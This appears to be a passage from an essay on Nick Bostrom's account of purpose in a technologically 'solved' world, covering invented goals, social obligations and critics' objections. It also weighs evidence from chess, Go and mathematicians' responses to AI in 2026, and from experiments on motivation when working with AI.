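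Autotelic activity adds something to Bostrom's list only if the activity itself has value, apart from the experience of flow. If flow is valuable only as an experience, it belongs with pleasure and richness of experience, which are already on the list. Csikszentmihalyi's climbers needed a hard climb to reach flow, but a technology that controlled mental states could presumably produce it in someone lying down.

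### Goals that people make up

Some activities, such as humming a tune or floating in the sea, require only a wish to do them. Many others, which are orthotelic in Kolnai's sense, also require a goal. Nobody can play golf, for example, without trying to get a ball into a hole. In a post-instrumental world, technology would already have achieved most of the goals that people now strive for, or could do so on request. People might be convinced that striving was valuable and still have nothing to strive for.

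Bostrom's solution is artificial purpose, a goal that people adopt or create to have something to pursue. The argument for autotelic activity is that doing certain things is valuable, and an artificial purpose makes it possible to do many of them. In conversation Bostrom tends not to separate the two ideas. He told Greenberg that artificial purpose "allows us to engage in" activities that could be intrinsically valuable.

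Golf is Bostrom's main example, as it was Hurka's. A golfer who only wanted her ball in each of the 18 holes could send a robot to put it there. But Bostrom describes a golfer's goal as getting the ball round the course with a club, so the limits on the means are part of the goal. A robot that drops the ball into every hole doesn't achieve that goal. Suits kept the goal and the rules separate, but on either description the player can't hand the task to a machine.

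Mountaineers already rule out some shortcuts. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of climbing Everest, where everyone agrees that taking a helicopter to the top would be cheating. Utopians could rule out shortcuts in the same way, though there would be many more of them.

Exercise and learning could regain their purpose in this way. A runner might set herself the goal of finishing a marathon on fitness she had gained by training. Robots that could condition her body overnight wouldn't help her meet that goal, so she would have a reason to use the treadmill again. She would have to decide exactly which kinds of help to exclude, which could take some thought in a world full of enhancements. Curiosity might survive in a similar way. Bostrom suggested to Bi that people with very long lives might not want all the answers at once and could save some mysteries for later, like bottles of a rare champagne.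 Like Suits's William Seeker, they would choose not to look up the answers.

People might not have to invent the goals themselves. Hammerton explains that in Bostrom's utopia, AI could design tasks and challenges to suit people's enhanced abilities. If so, Yorke's complaint that nobody can now say what utopian games would be is less worrying, because people today wouldn't have to design them.

Bostrom returned to the subject more recently in Max Raskin's *Interview with Nick Bostrom*. As a boy he disliked school and spent his free time making up games with friends. They invented a new one almost every day and changed the rules whenever that would make the game more fun. He now expects AI to surpass all human skills, including his own writing. When Raskin asked whether he'd had the right idea as a child, Bostrom agreed and said that "we might all be like children again". AI could help make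 up the games, unless making them up is an essential part of the fun, but people would have to play them themselves.

### Being needed by someone else

Bostrom accepts that some people will regard a purpose like getting a golf ball into 18 holes as fake, since nobody needs it done. They may want a reason to act that they didn't make up. His last defence, sociocultural entanglement, is meant to provide one. It covers purposes that survive because other people, or traditions, require a particular person to do something.

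Bostrom explained the idea to Greenberg using two people, A and B. A cares about B and wants B's wishes to come true, and B wishes that A would do a certain thing in person. Sending a machine wouldn't fulfil that wish, so A has a reason to do it that A didn't invent. B could even adopt the wish deliberately to give A a purpose. In the version that Astral Codex Ten describes, one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest.

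Bostrom admits that the example is a bit hokey, but he thinks subtler versions are common. Greenberg suggested a wedding speech. A couple might be disappointed to learn that an AI had written their friend's speech, even if it was very good. A handmade gift can express affection in a way that an identical machine-made object can't. Similarly, some traditions continue only if people take part. A community that built robots to perform its rituals wouldn't have kept up the tradition, and a person can't fast for Yom Kippur by having a machine do it.

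Activities that serve purposes like these needn't be autotelic. The friend who writes the wedding speech does it for the couple, whether or not writing it is enjoyable. Such activities are also exceptions to the post-instrumental condition, because they still require human effort. Bostrom can allow for them because he thinks machines would make nearly all human effort unnecessary, but not all of it.

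Bostrom thinks relationships are among the more likely sources of purpose to survive. When Bi raised the example of the perfect AI parent, Bostrom replied that a relationship between two particular people has a value that would be lost if one of them were replaced. The robot might be better at the practical side of parenting, and the child might never notice the switch, but someone who cares about truth in relationships could still object that a different being had taken the parent's place. This gives parents a reason to keep parenting that doesn't depend on how good they are at it, which softens the book's remark about harming the child.

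There may be other reasons to act that people barely notice now, which Bostrom calls quiet values. He compares them to stars, which are there during the day but become visible only after sunset. They might include honouring one's ancestors and giving one's life a beautiful shape. He thinks it makes sense to put urgent needs first while there is still pain to prevent and injustice to fight, and to care more about quiet values if nothing urgent remains.

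How much purpose people would give one another depends on whether they still wanted each other's company. Bostrom told Greenberg that AI companions might become better friends than most humans, and that a generation that grew up with them might see preferring real people as a hang-up. He wasn't sure they would be wrong. But people who spent most of their time with such companions would have fewer friends who wanted something specifically from them.

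## Whether activity for its own sake is enough: objections, replies and evidence

Someone could agree that golf would still be worth playing in Bostrom's world but doubt that a life of golf, tea and handmade gifts would have any meaning. Autotelic activity is only part of Bostrom's answer to this doubt, and some of his replies don't involve activity at all.

### Whether a meaningful life has to produce something good

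The philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory of meaning seems to count against utopia. As Hammerton explains it, a meaningful life must be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value in the world. Merely wishing patients well, without helping them as a nurse does, is not enough. Bostrom accepts that if machines do everything useful, people will lack this part of a meaningful life.

He may concede too much. An unnecessary contribution can still be a contribution, as when a surgeon saves a patient whom an equally good surgeon was available to treat. But Bostrom's machines would be better than the surgeon, so operating by hand would put the patient at needless risk, and it would be odd to find meaning in that. People could still produce value where it matters who does something, as when a friend gives a wedding speech. If Hurka is right that difficult achievements are good in themselves,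 a golfer also produces a little value by playing well. On Metz's theory, utopians' lives may therefore still have some meaning, though probably less than a nurse's life has now.

Bostrom replies that people could orient themselves to the good by loving and appreciating it. Utopia would contain more good things to love, and people would be better able to appreciate them. He asks why this wouldn't be enough. The reply will appeal to anyone who thinks a contemplative monk can lead a meaningful life. But it makes no use of autotelic activity, since a person can love the good without playing golf.

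He also offers a theory of his own, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose". According to a reader's review on Goodreads, it holds that a purpose is the meaning of a person's life if and only if it encompasses that life, the person has strong reason to embrace it, and the reason comes from outside their mundane existence. Serving God is an obvious candidate for a believer, because it bears on everything they do and the reason for it doesn't depend on their everyday wants. The definition doesn't require them to produce anything.

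Golf rarely meets this standard. Few people build their whole lives around it, and those who do seldom have a reason that goes beyond the game. Suits's John Striver could devote his life to carpentry and still fail the third condition. Singing might meet all three for a monk who sings the psalms, but he isn't singing only for the sake of singing. So even on Bostrom's theory, an activity can be well worth doing without giving a life its meaning.

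Hammerton thinks the theory is plausible but complains that Bostrom never defends it systematically against its rivals. He also finds a gap in Bostrom's fallback position that great pleasure and beauty might make up for a shortage of meaning. Suppose a utopian has far more pleasure than a nurse has today, but much less meaning. Bostrom would need to explain how to weigh pleasure against meaning to say which life is better, and he doesn't. Hammerton allows that the book may not have been intended as technical value theory.

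Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues in Bostrom's favour that most people today get by without transforming society or making any unique contribution to it, so it would be unfair to demand more of utopians. This counts against very high standards of meaning, but it doesn't fully answer Metz, because utopians might lose even the ordinary usefulness of a bus driver who gets people to work or a parent who feeds a child.

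The philosopher Miloš Agatonović (2025) argues that Bostrom overlooks how closely meaning and values are tied to work, which has traditionally been a way for people to realise themselves. The strength of this objection depends largely on what counts as work. If work means making things with skill and effort, Striver has plenty of it. If it means meeting needs that would otherwise go unmet, games can't replace it, and the objection is similar to Metz's.

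### Stakes that people invent

Alexander arranges Bostrom's proposals by how strict a reader is about what counts as cheating. Art, sports and mountaineering satisfy lenient readers. Stricter readers want to make a difference to somebody, and Alexander starts to find the proposals for them gimmicky, including one in which a person pledges to be sad unless someone else climbs Everest.

The pledge meets the demand as stated, because the climber spares the first person sadness if that person really would be sad otherwise. But the sadness exists only to give the climber something to do. Similarly, a man who breaks a window to give a glazier work makes the glazier useful, but does nothing that deserves thanks.

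Alexander suggests a more natural version, a contest that a community already cares about, such as the World Cup. Supporters want their own team to win, and they don't follow football to give the striker a purpose. A team of robots would therefore be no substitute, and a striker who scores makes the supporters happy. Their hopes are no more practical than the pledge, since nobody needs a ball to go into a net. But the striker didn't arrange for them to care and can't make them stop, which probably explains most of why this version doesn't feel like cheating.

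Few people can play in a World Cup, but members of village teams, choirs and amateur theatre companies also let others down if they don't turn up. Groups like these could give many people a purpose, if communities kept caring about them.

Alexander thinks religious ritual, or something like it, is the best the book can offer readers who want a purpose that doesn't depend on anyone choosing to supply it. He doubts that even this would survive. If superintelligent people worked out that no religion was true, they would stop practising, and if they proved one true, going to church might feel like a routine duty, like filing taxes. He also wonders how people could atone if they could edit out their sinfulness.

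### When everyone knows who will win

Complete knowledge may create a similar problem for sport. Alexander uses weightlifting as his example because success depends fairly directly on biology and training. Suppose scientists understood both completely. A computer could read a lifter's genes, prescribe the perfect regimen and predict exactly how much they would lift after one or two years. The few people with the best genes would then compete to follow their regimens most faithfully, and one might lose the gold medal because he missed a session to attend his mother's funeral.

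Team games would be harder to predict. A computer might give the Boston Red Sox a 78.6% chance of winning and be unable to do better because of random gusts of air. Alexander concedes that this is no worse than today's betting models. Engineered bodies worry him more. If players can buy robot bodies, the richest player wins. If a sport bans them, officials have to decide which of countless genetic and technical advantages are unfair, and players succeed by arguing over the rules.

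Csikszentmihalyi did hold that enjoyable challenges need a doubtful outcome, but the outcome only has to be in doubt for the player, so a lifter could decline to read the forecast. Sports already limit advantages, with weight classes in boxing and engine restrictions in motor racing, and utopians could agree to compete in standard bodies. The objection doesn't apply to activities that never depended on suspense, such as baking or playing a familiar piece of music. It is strongest against elite competition, where people care about finding out who is best and the contest loses much of its point if everyone already knows.

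Bostrom briefly mentions a more drastic remedy, which is to set aside zones without utopian technology. A climber who fell into a crevasse in one of them could not call for a machine to rescue her. Alexander says that Bostrom's sentences about these zones were the only ones in the book he appreciated without reservation. He extends the idea to zones where people have ordinary bodies, nobody understands genetics, and visitors have their knowledge erased and their intelligence reduced before they enter. Others might farm as the Amish do and go hungry if the corn failed.

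The zones would bring back uncertainty and danger, but it isn't clear that they would bring back need. A climber who has agreed on a safe word can still end the danger. Without one, she might beg for rescue while people outside decide whether to honour her earlier choice to go without it. Someone who moves to the farm from a world of plenty has chosen an unnecessary obstacle, which is what Suits meant by playing a game. A child born there, or a visitor who had forgotten the world outside, would really need the harvest. But then someone has deliberately exposed people to hunger so that their work will matter, which is much harder to defend than a dangerous sport.

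### Whose values, and which future

The economist Robin Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, doubts that Bostrom's question has much to do with the future. In his view, Bostrom asks how people like himself, "leftist academics in rich Western societies", would want to live. He thinks people from other cultures and earlier civilisations would find much less in the book about what they wanted, such as honour, enjoying the laments of the conquered, or having descendants as numerous as the stars. Hanson expects future cultures to differ from ours at least as much as past ones did.

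Ginevra Davis goes further in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*. She argues that any humans who lived to see a solved universe would change and would want to, so she considers one run by recognisable *Homo sapiens* a fantasy.

Peter McCluskey, reviewing the book on his blog Bayesian Investor, shares Hanson's complaint but draws a more hopeful conclusion. Bostrom notes that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose. McCluskey thinks this is a stronger argument than the book's main ones and can't see why Bostrom treats it as a minor detail. If people can learn not to need a purpose, utopia might require a change of outlook rather than a supply of invented goals. McCluskey expects his own feelings about purpose would change a great deal over millions of years.

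Hanson's examples show a limit of autotelic activity. Someone who wants to conquer an enemy wants the enemy to lose, and would probably not accept a good game of chess instead. But Bostrom has a reason to begin with present values. Hammerton reports Bostrom's view that civilisation may soon have to choose what kind of future it wants, and only people alive now can make that choice. They would do better to consult more than one culture. A change of values also wouldn't settle whether people had lost anything. A society that had stopped caring about purpose might have become wiser, or it might resemble Peer, Egan's contented woodworker.

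Eric Schwitzgebel instead disputes the premise that the world would stay "solved" in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025). He argues that technology can't give everyone first place in a contest or control over everyone else. Evolution will also continue wherever beings reproduce at different rates and pass on the traits that cause the difference. Once one AI system can copy itself and keep its descendants stable, its lineage can grow exponentially. Resources would run short even if those descendants could use nearly all the energy in a region expanding at almost the speed of light. A being that wanted to turn a mountain into sweets would have to compete with ten thousand superintelligences that wanted to use it for something else.

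Schwitzgebel concludes that such a world would still have difficult and important things to strive for. He doesn't predict hostile competition, and he thinks evolution might favour cooperation or good taste. However, the competitors he describes are superintelligences. Unmodified humans could contribute no more to their struggle than to a solved world, and they would be less safe. Bostrom's problem arises because human effort is redundant, and it could remain redundant even if the universe still held plenty of important work.

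### Chess and Go players since machines overtook them

Machines already outperform people at some things that people love doing. These cases are the closest available evidence about Bostrom's world, but they are still quite different from it. A chess player whom a computer can beat may still have a job, children or a neighbour who needs a lift to hospital. The cases show what happens when machines surpass the best humans at one activity, but not what happens when people have nothing useful left to do.

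Chess is the encouraging example, because people kept playing after computers surpassed them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a program on a phone can now beat any human. The website Chess.com nevertheless passed 100 million registered members in December 2022. Registrations overstate the number of regular players, and pandemic lockdowns and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* contributed much to the boom. Online players usually meet opponents of about their own strength, so they still have the perceived challenge that Csikszentmihalyi thought important. Chess had also never had much practical purpose for computers to take away.

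Lee Sedol, a South Korean who was one of the best Go players in the world, lost to the program AlphaGo by four games to one in March 2016. He retired in 2019, explaining that even if he became the top player, there was an entity nobody could defeat. In 2024 he told *The New York Times* that he had no longer been able to enjoy the game. Lee seems to have loved Go partly because he could be the best at it, or create something at the limit of what anyone could do. AlphaGo seems to have taken away that source of enjoyment, which amateurs never had.

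Most Go professionals kept playing after programs surpassed them, and they improved. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose after superhuman programs appeared, and players tried more new moves. The study didn't measure whether they enjoyed the game as much as before.

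### Mathematicians in the autumn of 2026

Mathematics is a more revealing case than chess because mathematicians believed their work contributed something. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A week later, in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he expected to prove any further theorems for enjoyment or edification, his own or other people's, rather than because anyone needed him to. In Csikszentmihalyi's terms, he expected to lose one of the exotelic reasons for his work and keep an autotelic one.

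Others weren't sure that the remaining reasons were enough. In *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, Kevin Buzzard says he is extremely excited but reports what less happy colleagues told him. One who works on fluids found the Navier–Stokes news "extremely depressing". A doctoral student had been stuck on a step in a proof, ChatGPT solved it at the first attempt, and the student wondered what the point of it all was.

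Some of this distress is about jobs. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes a talk at Berkeley in which Ken Ono, a mathematician who had left academia for an AI company, told an audience of about 150 that their profession might not exist when they graduated. They were angry, as people in any trade would be. Kirwin Hampshire, quoted in Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes*, gives a reason unrelated to employment, which is that the feeling of learning mathematics is bound up with discovery and creation. Hampshire's reaction suggests that many researchers would not be content, as Suits's William Seeker was, to work out answers already on file.

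A common response is that understanding mattered more than proofs all along. Buzzard cites an example from the mathematician Peter Scholze, a recent series of record-breaking elliptic curves. An earlier record came with a geometric explanation, but the two newest came as bare equations, and Scholze said mathematicians hadn't really learned anything from them. Terence Tao, quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for digesting proofs and finding the right one. This would give people useful work for as long as machines explain their results badly. But in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Matt Baker (2026) expects AI to be at least as creative as the best humans fairly soon, and it could presumably learn to explain too.

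Mark Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, comes closest to Bostrom's position. He argues that the value of mathematics lies in human engagement with it, whether for insight, for the sport of solving problems or for the joy of the craft. Machines can't make that engagement worthless by producing more theorems. But Braverman also wants society to keep training mathematicians so that humans can stay in charge of AI, a practical purpose he couldn't appeal to in Bostrom's world.

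Some mathematicians have created something like Alexander's zones. Proofs and Prompts' *The Association for Human Mathematics* (2026) announced a new organisation whose members promise not to work for AI companies or publish AI-generated text. Members can also pledge to do research without AI, including when looking for proofs or exploring examples. Association for Human Mathematics' *Members* listed 808 people in early October, 532 of whom had taken this further pledge. By October 21 the figures were 1,008 and 654, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l'IA d'OpenAI* (2026).

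So several hundred people have given up a more efficient means, much as Suits's players do. But their motives are mixed. Buzzard found that members also worried about the environment and about what AI might do to humanity. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, points out that they don't speak for mathematicians in general. The members also still have colleagues who read their papers, and universities pay many of them, so the pledge doesn't test whether they would continue doing mathematics only for its own sake.

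Borretti, in *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, predicts that hardly anyone would keep doing mathematics for its own sake, because very few people can sustain any activity for long on intrinsic motivation alone. They also care about status and being useful. Borretti gives no measurements. Amateur chess suggests that the claim overstates people's need to be useful, but chess players have opponents, ratings and clubs. A solitary hobby that nobody else would ever hear about would be a harder test.

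### Experiments on working with AI

Psychologists have begun to measure how AI affects motivation, though mostly in paid work and study. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu et al., *Scientific Reports*, 2025) describes four online experiments with 3,562 participants. People did a professional writing or brainstorming task, either with a generative AI model or alone, and then a different task. Those who had used AI did better on the first task but lost that advantage when they did the second alone. They felt more in control after switching to working alone, but their intrinsic motivation fell by about 11% on average and their boredom rose by about 20%.

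The drop came after participants stopped using the AI, so one explanation is that an ordinary task seems duller after an easy one. That might worry someone in a utopia who gave up a machine's help for an afternoon to write unaided. But the participants were doing short tasks that researchers had set. People who chose to write for pleasure might react differently, and experiments this brief can't show whether the boredom would last.

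Other research suggests that the part of the task the machine takes matters. According to Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work*, people find a task less meaningful and put less effort into it when they believe AI did the creative part. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* found that giving people a passive role in the early creative stages can lower their satisfaction and the quality of the work, and that stronger writers may suffer more from being left out. *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* proposes that people may enjoy a task less when AI makes the central decisions because they feel less autonomous and less competent.

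Results from education are more favourable. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites reviews and experiments in which AI-assisted teaching raised students' motivation, perhaps because quick feedback and suitable help made difficult material manageable. Those conditions resemble the ones Csikszentmihalyi linked to flow. A student with an AI tutor still does the learning, whereas a writer who receives a finished draft has little left to do. Utopians could choose the tutor and refuse the draft, but the students in these studies also had exams to pass and careers to prepare for, which are reasons to study that utopians might lack.
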